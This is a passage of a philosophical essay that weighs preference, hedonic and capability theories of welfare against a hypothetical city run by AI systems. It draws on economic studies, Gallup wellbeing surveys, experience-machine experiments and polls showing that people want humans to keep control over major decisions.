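Much of this disagreement is about whether recessions are offset by booms. If they are, stabilizing the economy removes both, and the net gain is tiny. If recessions are instead drops below an otherwise steady path, preventing them is pure gain. The safer conclusion is that preventing serious losses is worth a lot, but smoothing small fluctuations is not worth much.

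Order metrics combine catastrophes with minor fluctuations. A murder is a catastrophe for the victim and the family, even if it barely changes a city's average, and preventing one should not be treated as smoothing out a fluctuation. A slow permit, a noise complaint or a rowdy but harmless march is closer to a minor fluctuation. A government that reports a 40% fall in "disorder" could have prevented a great deal of misery or hardly any, depending on which of these it reduced.

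### What surveys add

All these calculations infer welfare from what people would choose. Another approach is to ask people how their lives are going and see whether their answers rise and fall with the economy. This evidence comes from a rival view of welfare, but it is a useful check on the economists' models.

*Is Business Cycle Volatility Costly?* (Wolfers, 2003) found that people report lower wellbeing where unemployment is more volatile. Eliminating that volatility would raise wellbeing about as much as lowering average unemployment by a quarter of a percentage point, which is a worthwhile but modest gain.

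De Neve, Ward and colleagues (2017), in *The Asymmetric Experience of Positive and Negative Economic Growth*, asked whether downturns hurt more than upturns help. They used three surveys: one of more than 150 countries, one of 15 European countries over four decades, and one of 2.3 million Americans. In each, they estimated the effect of years of growth separately from that of years of contraction, using quarters instead of years for the American data.

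In the worldwide survey, a 10% economic contraction went with a fall in life evaluation of 0.135 standard deviations, about a third of a step on a ladder from 0 to 10. A 10% expansion went with a rise of 0.023 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. Taking the three surveys together, De Neve and colleagues estimate that an economy needs 2% to 6% growth to make up for a 1% contraction. People also reported more worry and stress and less happiness and enjoyment in years of contraction, with no matching improvement in years of growth.

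The result is correlational, and it is weaker in the American data, where the basic estimates are 0.51 for contraction and 0.34 for growth. Rising unemployment explains only part of the asymmetry. In the European data, the pattern holds when 2007 to 2009 are excluded, so the financial crisis alone didn't produce it.

Lucas's model treats equal economic ups and downs as nearly harmless, whereas these surveys suggest that downturns hurt more than upturns help. The net effect is still small. Taken at face value, the worldwide estimates imply that people in an economy that grows 2% every year are better off by about 0.01 standard deviations a year, on average, than people in one that alternates between 6% growth and a 2% contraction. With the European estimates, the difference is about 0.05. Both figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that steadiness makes up most of how well people's lives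 go.

### The first welfare theorem

If smoothing is a minor part of welfare, the position must rest more on efficiency. Its defenders can cite the first theorem of welfare economics, under which a competitive market equilibrium is Pareto efficient.

The theorem needs some assumptions. People can trade everything they care about, nobody is powerful enough to influence prices, and everyone would always like a little more of something. For a simple economy in which people trade a fixed stock of goods, the proof takes four steps:

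1. Suppose the market outcome were not efficient, so that some other division of the goods made Ann better off and nobody worse off.
2. Ann's new bundle must cost more than she could afford at market prices, or she would already have bought it.
3. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as they had to spend. If it cost less, they could have bought it with money left over for something more, and ended up better off than they are.
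4. Added together, the new bundles cost more than all the goods in the economy are worth. But they consist of those same goods, which is a contradiction.

This result is impressive because nobody in the story is trying to serve the public, but it leaves out several things that matter for welfare.

Efficiency leaves out distribution, because it is judged relative to what everyone owned at the start, however unequal that was. It also leaves out where preferences come from, so adaptive preferences are counted like any others, and it omits goods that have no price, such as clean air, a friend's loyalty, or a say in how the police behave. Amartya Sen also proved that efficiency can conflict with even a very small guarantee of personal choice.

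The theorem is also limited to markets, in which people show what they want by what they buy. If AI systems allocate homes, jobs and medical care directly, they need another way to learn what people want, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will learn this correctly.

### Necessary for welfare, or a measure of it?

I think the Hobbesian argument shows that people can't live well without a good deal of order. It doesn't follow that a society with more order has more welfare. Similarly, a blood oxygen reading of 70% is an emergency, but a patient with advanced cancer can have a reading of 99%.

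The same point can be put as a formula if we treat welfare as *S* × *G*, where *S* is security on a scale from 0 to 1 and *G* is everything that security makes possible, such as work, knowledge, company and art. When *S* is close to 0, welfare is close to 0 whatever *G* is, as Hobbes claimed. But when *S* is 1, welfare equals *G*, so two perfectly secure societies can differ enormously in welfare and no order metric will detect the difference. In the Emergence AI simulation, the GPT-5-mini town had only two crimes, but all its inhabitants died.

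A defender who replies that order still makes up most of welfare, because people would lose nearly everything without it, is confusing total value with marginal value. Losing all water would kill everyone, but another glass is worth almost nothing to someone with a working tap. Barro's 20% and Lucas's 0.05% differ for a similar reason. When an index rises from 94 to 96, it measures a marginal change, which may be worth little.

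Lucas describes a standard model in which booms and recessions are the economy's efficient response to changes in technology, so a policy that suppressed them would lower welfare. He doesn't think this fully explains real recessions, but the model shows that calm and preference satisfaction can move in opposite directions.

Hobbes thought welfare included more than safety. He defines the safety of the people as "not … a bare preservation, but also all other contentments of life", which people gain by their own lawful work. A Hobbesian therefore has to ask what the residents of a safe city do with their safety.

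### The verdict on the managed city

On this position, the residents of the managed city are well off, probably better off than any population in history. They have the security that Hobbes thought worth almost any sacrifice. Because nobody is in want, the city has also removed the risk of personal ruin, which accounted for most of the welfare loss among the poorest households in Krusell and Smith's model.

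The residents decide nothing important, and a preference economist would ask whether they want to. Because the city is efficient by stipulation, either no resident wants more say, or some do and giving it to them would make others worse off. The economist could then ask how much consumption each resident would give up to have the decisions back. On this view, a resident who wouldn't give up any has lost no welfare by not making them.

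The verdict is less secure on catastrophe, because the case for the city depends heavily on its preventing disasters and nothing in the description shows that its own systems won't cause one. On the figures above, if a system failure that cut consumption by 40% for a year had a 2% chance of happening each year, residents would lose on average more than ten times what they gain from the end of ordinary business cycles. A defender who relies on Barro and Bostrom to justify the city's controls has to count that risk too.

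This position relies little on residents' statements that they are content, because a preference economist cares whether people get what they would choose. Someone can get everything she would choose and still feel miserable.

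## The second position: welfare is how life feels and how people rate it

The second position holds that welfare is how life feels to the person living it, or how they rate it overall. A woman who gets everything she would choose and still feels miserable is a puzzle for a preference economist, but on this view her life is simply going badly. Safe streets and short queues are good for her only if they improve her feelings or her rating of her life, so researchers have to measure people's feelings and ratings directly.

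### Feelings and judgements

Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that pleasant feelings outweigh unpleasant ones. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher most associated with the view, listed the pleasures of skill, friendship, memory and power as well as those of food and sex. A hedonist can therefore count it as a loss when people no longer run things, but only if they miss the pleasure of doing so.

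The best argument for hedonism is that things seem to stop being good for a person once they no longer affect how anyone feels. If a friendship brought no one comfort, interest or amusement, and losing it would cause no grief, it is hard to see how it would benefit the person who has it. Pain supports hedonism more directly, since nobody needs a further theory to explain why toothache is bad.

Other supporters care about a person's judgement of her life as a whole. Their strongest argument is that if a woman knows her own circumstances and says her life is going well, a philosopher or an official needs a very good reason to overrule her, and officials have often been wrong when they tried. L. W. Sumner, who defends a view of this kind in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), adds that the judgement must be informed and autonomous, meaning that she knows the relevant facts and nobody has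 conditioned her to hold her standards. That condition is sensible, but someone has to decide whether she meets it, which again allows a philosopher to overrule her.

People's feelings and their judgements of their lives usually move together, but not always. In Gallup's *State of the World's Emotional Health 2025* (2025), women worldwide report more sadness, worry, stress, anger and physical pain than men. Yet 29% of women rate their lives highly enough to count as "thriving", compared with 27% of men. Which sex is better off therefore depends on whether welfare is defined by feelings or by life ratings.

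### How researchers measure feelings and ratings

The most direct way to measure feelings is experience sampling, in which a phone prompts participants at random moments to record how they feel. This avoids errors of memory, but it is expensive and the interruptions are annoying, so large surveys usually ask about the day before. Gallup's interviewers ask yes-or-no questions about whether people felt emotions such as worry or enjoyment during a lot of the previous day.

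According to Gallup's *State of the World's Emotional Health 2026* (2026), 38% of adults reported a lot of worry in 2025, 36% stress, 33% physical pain, 26% sadness and 23% anger. These questions record whether people had a feeling, not how strong it was, so mild worry and terror both count as a yes. Positive emotions can also persist alongside a good deal of distress, as Gallup notes, so a survey that asked about only one could miss the other.

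The standard measure for overall ratings is Cantril's ladder, which dates from 1965. The interviewer describes a ladder with steps from 0 to 10, where the top is the best possible life for the respondent and the bottom is the worst, and asks which step she is on now. Each respondent decides what the top would be, so someone who can't imagine a life much better than her own may place herself near it.

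Kaiser and Oswald tested whether people's ratings of their feelings predict what they later do in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (2022), using about 700,000 observations from surveys that followed tens of thousands of people in three countries over time. People who gave low ratings to their job, partner or neighbourhood were more likely to leave later, and the relationship was close to a straight line. This suggests that the ratings are meaningful in ordinary countries. In the managed city, where residents decide nothing important, researchers would have few such choices to check the ratings against.

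The wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, turns ratings into a quantity that governments can add up. One WELLBY is a change of one point in life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year:

WELLBYs gained = number of people × average change in rating × years

If a policy raises the ratings of 100,000 people by 0.3 for two years, it produces 60,000 WELLBYs. In its 2021 guidance on wellbeing, the British Treasury values one WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. At £13,000 each, the policy's WELLBYs would be worth about £780 million, which an official can compare with its cost.

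This position can also measure the value of order in the same unit, the WELLBY. Suppose a murder victim would have lived another 40 years at a rating of 7. If a rating of 0 is the point at which life is neither good nor bad for someone, the murder destroys 280 WELLBYs, before counting anyone's grief or fear. Preventing it does as much good as raising 2,800 people's ratings by a tenth of a point for a year. But if the neutral point is 2, as some researchers think possible, the loss is 200. Life satisfaction surveys don't usually include a question about where that point is.

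Adding ratings together also assumes that every step on the scale is worth the same, which nobody has shown. Suppose everyone in one city is at 6, while in another city half the people are at 3 and half at 10. The second city's average is higher, at 6.5. But if steps above 7 are worth only half as much as the steps below, the people at 10 count as 8.5, and the second city's average falls to 5.75, below the first city's. In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019), the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang showed that researchers can reverse most rankings of average happiness by stretching or squeezing the scale, without changing anyone's answer. Kaiser and Oswald's nearly straight lines are some evidence against very uneven stretching, but they aren't conclusive.

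### Calm as a feeling

Psychologists often describe emotions by how pleasant they are and how much arousal they involve. Excitement and stress both involve high arousal, but excitement is pleasant and stress is unpleasant. Calm, boredom and gloom all involve low arousal, but only calm is pleasant. So a bored person may look much like a calm one, and sensors that detected only how quiet people were could confuse the two.

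Large surveys long asked mostly about lively emotions such as enjoyment and laughter. In 2020, Gallup and a Japanese foundation, Wellbeing for Planet Earth, added questions about calm, peace and balance to the Gallup World Poll. *Insights from the First Global Survey of Balance and Harmony*, a chapter of the 2022 World Happiness Report, gives the most thorough analysis of the answers. Its main questions were whether people felt calm during a lot of the previous day, whether they felt at peace with their lives, whether the various parts of their lives were in balance, and whether they would prefer an exciting life or a calm one.

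Worldwide, 74.3% of respondents preferred a calm life, 17.4% preferred an exciting one, and about 8% said both. Crabtree and Lai's *The World Prefers a Calm Life to an Exciting Life* gives slightly different totals from the same research, 72% and 16%, and breaks the answers down by region. The preference for calm was strongest in East Asia, at 85%. It was 82% in Latin America, 75% in the United States and Canada, and 68% in Western Europe. South Asia was lowest at 56%, largely because 24% of people there wanted both.

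The World Happiness Report chapter claims that most people chose calm in all but two countries, Vietnam and Georgia. But by its own figures, fewer than half did in Israel, Cambodia and Kyrgyzstan as well. Crabtree and Lai claim, more carefully, that people who preferred calm outnumbered those who preferred excitement by at least 15 points in 114 of 116 countries.

This is decent evidence that ordinary people want a calm life. But the survey was done in 2020, and Crabtree and Lai warn that the first year of the pandemic may have made calm unusually appealing. The question also offers only "calm" and "exciting", and a respondent who pictures calm as a secure job, a quiet home and a say in local affairs isn't expressing a preference for the managed city.

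People may also value calm most when they lack it. Preference for a calm life was somewhat more common in poorer countries (a correlation of −0.21 with income per person), and preference for an exciting one was more common in richer countries (0.37). In El Salvador, then known for gang violence, 90.4% preferred calm. The World Happiness Report chapter suggests that security frees people in rich countries to look for excitement. If so, people whose government provides perfect calm could come to want something else. A comparison of countries at one moment can't establish that, but it is a reason not to assume that demand for calm is unlimited.

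### Do calm people rate their lives higher?

Calm, peace and balance seem to be only slightly related to how people rate their lives. Feeling calm yesterday had a correlation of 0.11 with position on the ladder, while being at peace with one's life and having a balanced life each had a correlation of 0.25. By itself, calm can account for about 1% of the variation in ratings, and each of the others for about 6% (the squares of the correlations).

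The chapter then estimates how much each answer is associated with a higher life rating, other things being equal, using data from 95,182 people in 113 countries. People at peace with their lives rated them 0.46 points higher than people who weren't, and having a balanced life was associated with a further 0.37 points. Having felt calm the day before was associated with a difference of 0.02 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. (The chapter's text calls all three associations statistically significant, but in its table the one for calm isn't.) Balance was associated with a larger difference in East Asia than in rich Western countries (0.58 points versus 0.29), while peace was associated with a larger difference in the West (0.73 versus 0.28).

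Calm may still matter to welfare despite its weak link to life ratings, for two reasons. First, the estimate holds worry, stress, anger and sadness constant, and much of the value of a calm day presumably lies in not being worried or stressed. Worry alone went with a rating 0.27 points lower. Second, hedonists count a calm afternoon as welfare in itself, whether or not it changes how anyone rates her life the next day, so the weak link is a problem only for those who think ratings are what matters.

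The larger numbers for peace and balance also need some caution. Both questions, like the ladder, require people to judge their life as a whole, so it isn't surprising that the answers agree. The chapter also points out that being at peace *with* one's life may mean accepting it, which is different from having a peaceful life.

### A calm person and a calm society

The survey data are a good reason not to accept crime figures as evidence of calm, though a government that wants to show that its people are calm will be tempted to use them.

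Tajikistan had the world's highest score on Gallup's Law and Order Index in 2025, but in the 2020 survey only 59.1% of its people said they had felt calm the day before, one of the ten lowest shares of any country. In Jamaica, which had one of the world's highest murder rates, 93.8% had felt calm. Vietnam had the highest share, at 94.7%, although its people were the least likely to want a calm life. These are single surveys from different years, and people in different countries may understand "calm" differently. Still, gaps this large make it unwise to infer that people feel calm because their country is orderly.

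Gallup made a more systematic comparison in its 2025 report, using the Global Peace Index. Sadness, worry and anger were more common in less peaceful countries, even after Gallup accounted for national income. Enjoyment, laughter, rest and feeling respected were less common there, but those links disappeared after the same adjustment. Gallup concludes that peace reduces distress without adding a "positive emotional dividend" beyond what goes with wealth.

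That fits the evidence on recessions, in which losses hurt more than gains help. It is also plausible when a shock has a known date. In Ukraine, the share of people who worried a lot rose from 31% in 2021 to 52% after Russia invaded in 2022. But the comparison across countries can't show whether instability causes unhappiness or the reverse, and Gallup itself suggests that widespread unhappiness can make a country less stable. It also doesn't show that people in a peaceful society must be joyless. The managed city is free from want as well as crime, and Gallup's results give some reason to expect enjoyment where people are prosperous.

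### The experience machine

The best-known objection to hedonism is that a life could feel wonderful and still lack something important. The American philosopher Robert Nozick made this case in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. A woman inside it would feel that she was writing a great novel or making a friend while she floated in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. She wouldn't know it was an illusion. Anyone else could plug in too, so she wouldn't need to stay outside to look after them. Nozick asked whether she should plug in for life.

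Nozick thought most of us would refuse. As an argument against hedonism, the story runs like this:

1. If hedonism is true, nothing affects how well a person's life goes for her except how it feels from the inside.
2. Life in the machine would feel better than her ordinary life.
3. So if hedonism is true, life in the machine would be better for her.
4. But it wouldn't be better for her.
5. So hedonism is false.

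Nearly all the dispute is about step 4. People's reluctance to plug in is supposed to support it, but they could be reluctant for reasons that have nothing to do with their own welfare. Someone might refuse because she thinks plugging in is self-indulgent, or because she doesn't believe the machine would work.

The machine is also a problem for the simplest life-satisfaction view, since the woman in the tank would rate her life a 10. Sumner avoids this problem by requiring that she be informed, which she isn't, because her rating rests on the false belief that she is a novelist.

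Nozick gave three reasons for refusing the machine. We want to do things and not just have the experience of doing them, we want to be a certain kind of person, and we want contact with a reality that people haven't manufactured. In the managed city, the food, homes and friendships are real, and nobody has deceived the residents about where they are, but they have little chance to do anything important. A reader who rejects the machine only because it is fake does not yet have a reason to reject the city.

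### What happened when researchers asked people

People may refuse the machine mainly because it isn't the life they already have. Psychologists call this status quo bias, a preference for the current state of affairs just because it is current. Felipe De Brigard tested the idea by reversing the scenario in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010). He asked American undergraduates to imagine learning that they had been in an experience machine all along, by mistake, and could now leave or stay.

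Many of De Brigard's students chose to stay, though nearly all of them should have left if people want reality above all. Of those told nothing about their real lives, 46% stayed. The share was 50% among those told they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, and 87% among those told they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison.

Many people, then, are willing to live in an illusion when it is the life they know. But the groups were small, and the results don't fit hedonism especially well either. About half of the students who knew nothing about their real lives would have given up everything familiar to return to them, even though both status quo bias and a wish for guaranteed pleasure should have kept them in the machine.

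Dan Weijers tried to remove the bias altogether in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2014). When he gave people a story much like Nozick's, 84% declined to plug in. In another version, he asked about a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, so both lives were equally familiar to him. Nearly all his best experiences had been in the machine. Weijers asked what would be best for the stranger himself, leaving aside other people and any risk of malfunction, and 55% chose the machine.

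This is the most useful of the experiments, because Weijers asked people about welfare directly instead of asking what they would do. The large majority for reality disappeared when he changed the question, but he changed several things at once, so it isn't clear how much of the difference status quo bias explains. And 45% still thought the less pleasant life would be better for the stranger, which counts against the claim that hedonism is common sense.

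In *Nozick's experience machine: An empirical study* (2018), Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that 29% of people would enter the machine, but 53% would take a pill that gave them equally pleasant experiences. Some people therefore seem to be put off by the machine's tank and electrodes. When the pill instead improved how well people functioned in the real world, 89% would take it.

The gap between 53% and 89% matters more for the managed city than anything about tanks. It suggests that many people want to be able to do things, not only to feel good. The experiment can't show whether they want this because they think it would make their lives better or for some other reason.

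The experiments weaken the original argument against hedonism a good deal. Support for its central intuition shifts from 84% to 45% depending on how the scenario is described, which makes that intuition a poor foundation for a theory of welfare. But the experiments don't prove hedonism, because a vote can't settle a philosophical question, and 55% would be far too small a majority even if it could.

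### Would Americans accept an AI-run future?

In November 2026 Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, asked slightly more than 2,000 American adults about something closer to the managed city, futures that AI companies present as successes. Teslo (2026) reports in *Building an unpopular world* that 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, 67% took a negative view of an AI-run future, and 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions. Asked about a world without work, 65% were against it, 20% were in favour and 15% were unsure. Fifty-eight percent said they would press a button to stop AI from advancing.

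With a sample of this size, random error is only about two percentage points. The wording of the questions is a bigger concern, because few respondents will have a settled opinion about superintelligence. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) criticized an earlier Blue Rose survey for leading with the 69% who thought superintelligent AI would be "mostly harmful", when 44% of Americans were optimistic about AI's future and 41% pessimistic. ITIF, a think tank that usually defends the technology industry, also objected that the firm had shown people a political advertisement with an unfounded claim about job losses and measured how much it moved them towards Democratic candidates. These complaints concern a different survey, but they are a reason to treat the November percentages as approximate.

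Other researchers have found similar reluctance. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a survey by a Rutgers-led project in which 72% of adults had used a major AI tool and 27% used one every day. Yet fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans, college admission or parole without human supervision. This is better evidence in one way, since people know what a loan or a parole hearing is. It also shows that many people who have used AI share the reluctance.

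Teslo calls the Blue Rose results a rejection of "AI gone right", and thinks people sense that these futures would erode their control and the leverage their work gives them. That is possible, but the percentages alone don't show people's reasons. Someone who presses the stop button may be afraid of AI gone wrong, and someone who dislikes a world without work may be worried about paying rent.

If every respondent had understood and believed the happy version, their refusal would be strong evidence, on a preference theory, that such a life would be worse for them. Hedonists and life-satisfaction theorists would still treat it as only a forecast, and people are often poor at forecasting how they would feel in circumstances they have never known. These theorists would want to hear from people who had lived in an AI-run society for ten years.

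Status quo bias is a problem here too, because everyone in the survey lives in a society run by humans. The equivalent of De Brigard's test would be to ask people who had grown up under AI management whether they wanted human government back, even if burglaries and waiting lists came back with it. Many might refuse that as well. Nobody can run this test yet, and its result is uncertain.

People who dislike these futures sometimes compare their inhabitants to well-kept pets. The comparison has force because a healthy, loved dog may be as well off as a dog can be, and most people still wouldn't want its life. One explanation is that a person who lived like a dog would soon be bored and lonely, which a hedonist can also count against that life. If we stipulate that she would be neither, the remaining objection may be to her having an owner at all. That could be a good reason to refuse the life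 even if it would be pleasant.

Supporters of the second position still have to consider the polls, because if a government imposed such a future on people who hated the idea, their anger and humiliation would count as lost welfare, at least until they got used to it.

### *Brave New World*

Aldous Huxley's 1932 novel *Brave New World* is the example usually cited against a society that makes contentment its aim. Its World State grows people in bottles, conditions them from infancy to like the work it will give them, and supplies a drug, soma, for any bad mood that remains. Mustapha Mond, one of its rulers, explains that the state has given up serious art and free science for stability. John, who grew up outside it on a reservation, claims "the right to be unhappy".

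Most readers of *Brave New World* side with John, but the novel is an imperfect test of hedonism because a hedonist can also object to much of what happens in it. Several main characters are plainly unhappy, the state exiles people who don't fit in, and John kills himself. A hedonist has a harder time objecting to the lives of the conditioned workers who like their jobs, and if she is consistent, she will say that their lives go well. Sumner can disagree, because the state has manufactured the standards by which those workers judge their lives.

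### The verdict on the managed city

On this view, the residents are well off if they feel as they say they do. The absence of crime, want and queues matters only because it makes them content. Whether their reports are honest is a separate question, but it is especially important to supporters of this view because they have no other evidence of welfare.

"Content" is also a vague word. A resident who calls herself content could rate her life at 6 on the ladder or at 9, and could mean that she enjoys most of her days or that nothing is wrong. If the average rating were 6, the city would be doing worse than several existing countries that have crime, queues and elections. Under the second position, the city should then copy those countries, whatever the order metrics showed.

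Suppose instead that the residents answer honestly and their average rating is 8. Someone proposes giving them back their votes and their choice of work, and a trial shows that this lowers the average by 0.2, because people argue and some of them fail. In a city of a million, that would be a loss of 200,000 WELLBYs a year. Anyone who thinks welfare consists only of ratings would have to say that the change makes the residents worse off. They would have to recommend it just as firmly if it raised the average by 0.2, because in their view the residents' power to decide matters only through its effect on ratings.

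The systems could also raise the average by changing the residents instead of the city. If a mild drug in the water lifted everyone's mood as much as better housing would, and cost less, a hedonist who looked only at welfare would have to prefer the drug. She could object to side effects, or to the misery that would follow if the supply ran out, but without those risks she would have no objection on the residents' behalf.

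## The third position: flourishing needs agency and capability

A supporter of the third position would object to the drug in the water even if it had no side effects and never ran out. She thinks a contented life can lack part of what makes a life good for the person living it. The drug would make residents feel better without changing anything they do or could do.

### Aristotle on activity

Aristotle uses the word *eudaimonia*, usually translated as "happiness" or "flourishing", for the best life a human being can have. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, from the fourth century BC, he argues that it consists in doing something:

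1. If a thing has a characteristic activity, its good lies in doing that activity well. A good flautist, for example, plays the flute well.
2. The characteristic activity of human beings is living by reason, since plants also grow and animals also perceive.
3. So the human good is reasoning and acting well, over a complete life.

Aristotle adds that a man could have every virtue and sleep through his whole life, and nobody would say he had flourished. He compares this to the Olympic Games, where the prizes go to people who compete, even if someone stronger is in the crowd. He also thinks people need friends, health and some money, so he would count the managed city's security in its favour.

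The argument has a well-known weakness in step 2. Cruelty for fun is characteristic of humans too, and doing it well doesn't make anyone's life better. It also isn't obvious that being a good example of a human is good *for* the person. Many modern supporters therefore drop the argument about characteristic activity and defend a list of goods directly, an approach Derek Parfit called an objective list theory. They rely on cases such as a man who is happy because he doesn't know that his wife and friends despise him.

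How badly off the managed city's residents are depends on whether we accept an objective list theory of welfare or Aristotle's account. On a list theory, agency is one good among six or seven, and residents who lack it may still have plenty of the others. But if welfare is rational activity, as Aristotle holds, people who decide nothing important lack most of it.

### Fasting and starving

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, developed the capability approach from 1979 onwards because he thought both incomes and feelings were poor measures of how people live. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) explains that he distinguishes functionings, the things a person does or is (such as being well nourished, educated or married), from capabilities, her real opportunities to achieve those functionings. A woman with the legal right to vote has no real opportunity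 to do so if the polling station is 200 kilometres away and she has no transport.

In a simplified version of Sen's notation, let *x* be the goods a person uses and *f* the way she turns them into a life. What she achieves is then

*b* = *f*(*x*)

and her capability set, *Q*, contains every *b* she could reach by choosing differently among the goods and the ways of using them that are open to her. Two people with the same income can have very different *Q*s. If one of them uses a wheelchair and the city is full of stairs, the same money gets her to fewer places, and she must also spend some of it on the wheelchair.

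Sen thinks feelings are no better a guide. If the wheelchair user is cheerful by nature and her able-bodied neighbour is hard to please, a government that wanted to equalise happiness would have to give more to the neighbour.

Sen's best-known example contrasts a person who is fasting with one who is starving. The two may be equally malnourished, but the person fasting could eat and has chosen not to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* concludes that an evaluation has to consider both what people achieve and what they were free to achieve. In the notation above, the two people have the same *b* but different *Q*.

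This clearly matters for what we owe the two people, but less clearly for their welfare. If the city's systems assign a woman to nursing, and she would have picked it from a list of fifty jobs, a critic can say that the other forty-nine add nothing, because options are useful for helping people find work that suits them and the systems have already found hers. Sen replies that choosing is itself part of living well, so choosing to be a nurse and being assigned to nursing are different functionings.

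Sen also separates agency from wellbeing. A hunger striker who wins her cause succeeds as an agent but badly damages her own welfare. So Sen does not simply hold that more agency means more welfare. Anyone who wants to include capabilities in a welfare measure must still rank sets of options, which is a hard formal problem.

### What an AI manager could supply

Sen declined to say which capabilities matter most, but the philosopher Martha Nussbaum lists ten. She thinks a decent society must bring everyone up to a threshold on all ten, and that plenty of one can't make up for a lack of another. She doesn't divide them by who can provide them, but that is easy enough to do.

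| Nussbaum's capability | What the city's systems could supply | What residents must do themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Life of normal length | Safety, medicine | Very little |
| Bodily health | Food, housing, care | Very little |
| Bodily integrity | Protection from assault | Make their own sexual and reproductive choices |
| Senses, imagination and thought | Schools, books, instruments | Think, write, play music |
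| Emotions | Freedom from fear | Love, grieve, be angry |
| Practical reason | Information and advice | Form an idea of a good life and plan their own |
| Affiliation | Protection from discrimination | Be friends with each other |
| Other species | Parks, healthy wildlife | Care about them |
| Play | Time and places | Play |
| Control over one's environment | Secure possessions | Take part in politics, choose and do work |

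The systems could supply the first two items almost completely and good conditions for most of the others. Nothing in the city's description stops residents from playing football or falling in love. The city clearly fails on practical reason and control over one's environment, because the systems make every decision that residents would need to make to exercise these two capabilities.

Nussbaum generally asks governments to provide adults with capabilities but not to require their use. A city could meet her standard even if most people never went to a meeting, as long as they really could go and it would matter if they did.

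### Sour grapes

If residents say they don't want to decide anything, supporters of both previous positions have good reason to believe them. Supporters of the third position can reply that this may be an adaptive preference.

In La Fontaine's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster uses the fable in *Sour grapes* (2016, the online edition of a chapter from his 1983 book) to raise a problem for utilitarians. On a preference theory, the fox loses nothing by being kept from grapes he doesn't want. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them, so it is odd to use his preference to justify keeping them from him.

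Sen argues that people who have been poor or subordinate all their lives often learn to want little and enjoy small mercies, because constant disappointment would be unbearable. He cites a 1944 survey in Singur, near Calcutta, from the year after the Bengal famine. About 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows. Sen thinks the widows were worse off and had learned not to complain. The survey alone can't prove this, because some widows may really have been healthier, but a gap that large is hard to take at face value in a place where widows were among the poorest people.

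### Telling adaptation from good sense

Everyone adjusts their wishes to what is possible. A footballer whose injury ends his career may take up coaching and come to prefer it, and it would be silly to discount his contentment. So the third position needs a test for which adjustments to discount.

Elster looks at how a preference formed. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that, for Elster, sour grapes is a non-conscious reaction to the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. Deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might, is different because the person knows what she is doing. Elster also argues that if someone is free both to do a thing and not to do it, that is enough to show that necessity didn't produce her wish to do it.

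Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* argues that many preferences other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are rational and worth pursuing. His test, roughly, is whether the person would endorse the preference on reflection. This respects people's judgement, but someone raised to think she deserves little might, on reflection, endorse her preference for little.

In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader starts from the content of the preference. She counts a preference as inappropriately adaptive if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, formed in conditions that were bad for her flourishing, and would probably change once she had better conditions and had thought it over. She warns outsiders not to assume that such a person can't think for herself. A woman who eats last so that her husband won't throw her out may be choosing the best of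 her bad options, and she needs better ones.

Khader's test could almost be run as an experiment in the managed city. The systems could let residents run the schools in some districts for ten years, then ask them whether they wanted to give up control. If most did, the charge of adaptation would look weak. If most refused, that would be some evidence for the charge, though their preferences may also have adapted to running the schools.

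### Who is being dismissed?

People can use the idea of adaptive preferences to justify contempt. Once an official decides that poor women or disabled people have adapted to their circumstances, nothing they say in their own favour counts.

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes raises this objection on behalf of disabled people, many of whom say their lives are good and that they wouldn't want to be "cured". A critic who dismisses this testimony as adaptation must already believe that disability makes lives worse, which is the point in dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* likewise holds that definitions should not stipulate that disability is harmful.

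Barnes's objection also applies to the managed city. People can adapt to good conditions as well as bad ones, so the residents' adaptation to life without decisions doesn't show that this life is bad for them. It only makes their contentment weaker evidence that they are well off. To show that life without decisions is bad, a critic needs an independent reason to think that agency is good for people.

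Begon offers a way to keep the concept of adaptive preference without insulting the people it describes. She argues that a preference can be a poor guide to what society owes a person without being a poor guide to her interests. A man who has never had a vote and doesn't miss it is still entitled to one, and we can say so without calling him confused. In *Disability, rationality, and justice*, she holds that both kinds of adaptive preference are non-autonomous but only the kind that misleads people about their own wellbeing is irrational. This seems right, but it is a problem for the third position, because if the residents are owed a say whether or not it would make them better off, the complaint is about justice rather than their welfare.

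### Measuring flourishing

The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele measures flourishing with twelve survey questions, two for each of six domains: happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. People answer each question on a scale from 0 to 10, and the index is the average of their answers. The character questions ask whether respondents always act to promote good and whether they can give up some happiness now for more later. One financial security question asks how often they worry about safety, food or housing, so the index directly includes a measure of order.

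*The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results from 202,898 adults in 22 countries and territories, most of whom answered in 2023. Indonesia had the highest average score, at 8.10, followed by Israel (7.87) and the Philippines (7.71). The United States scored 7.11, the United Kingdom 6.79 and Japan, the lowest, 5.89.

These averages don't follow income. *The psychometric network of individual flourishing across nationally representative samples* lists GDP per person as $80,412 in the United States and $1,326 in Tanzania. Yet Tanzania scored 7.19, about the same as the United States. Without the financial questions, Tanzania scored 7.48 and the United States 7.18. Reported meaning tends to be lower in richer countries. VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues don't claim that growth destroys meaning, and they suggest that declining religion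 may explain much of the pattern.

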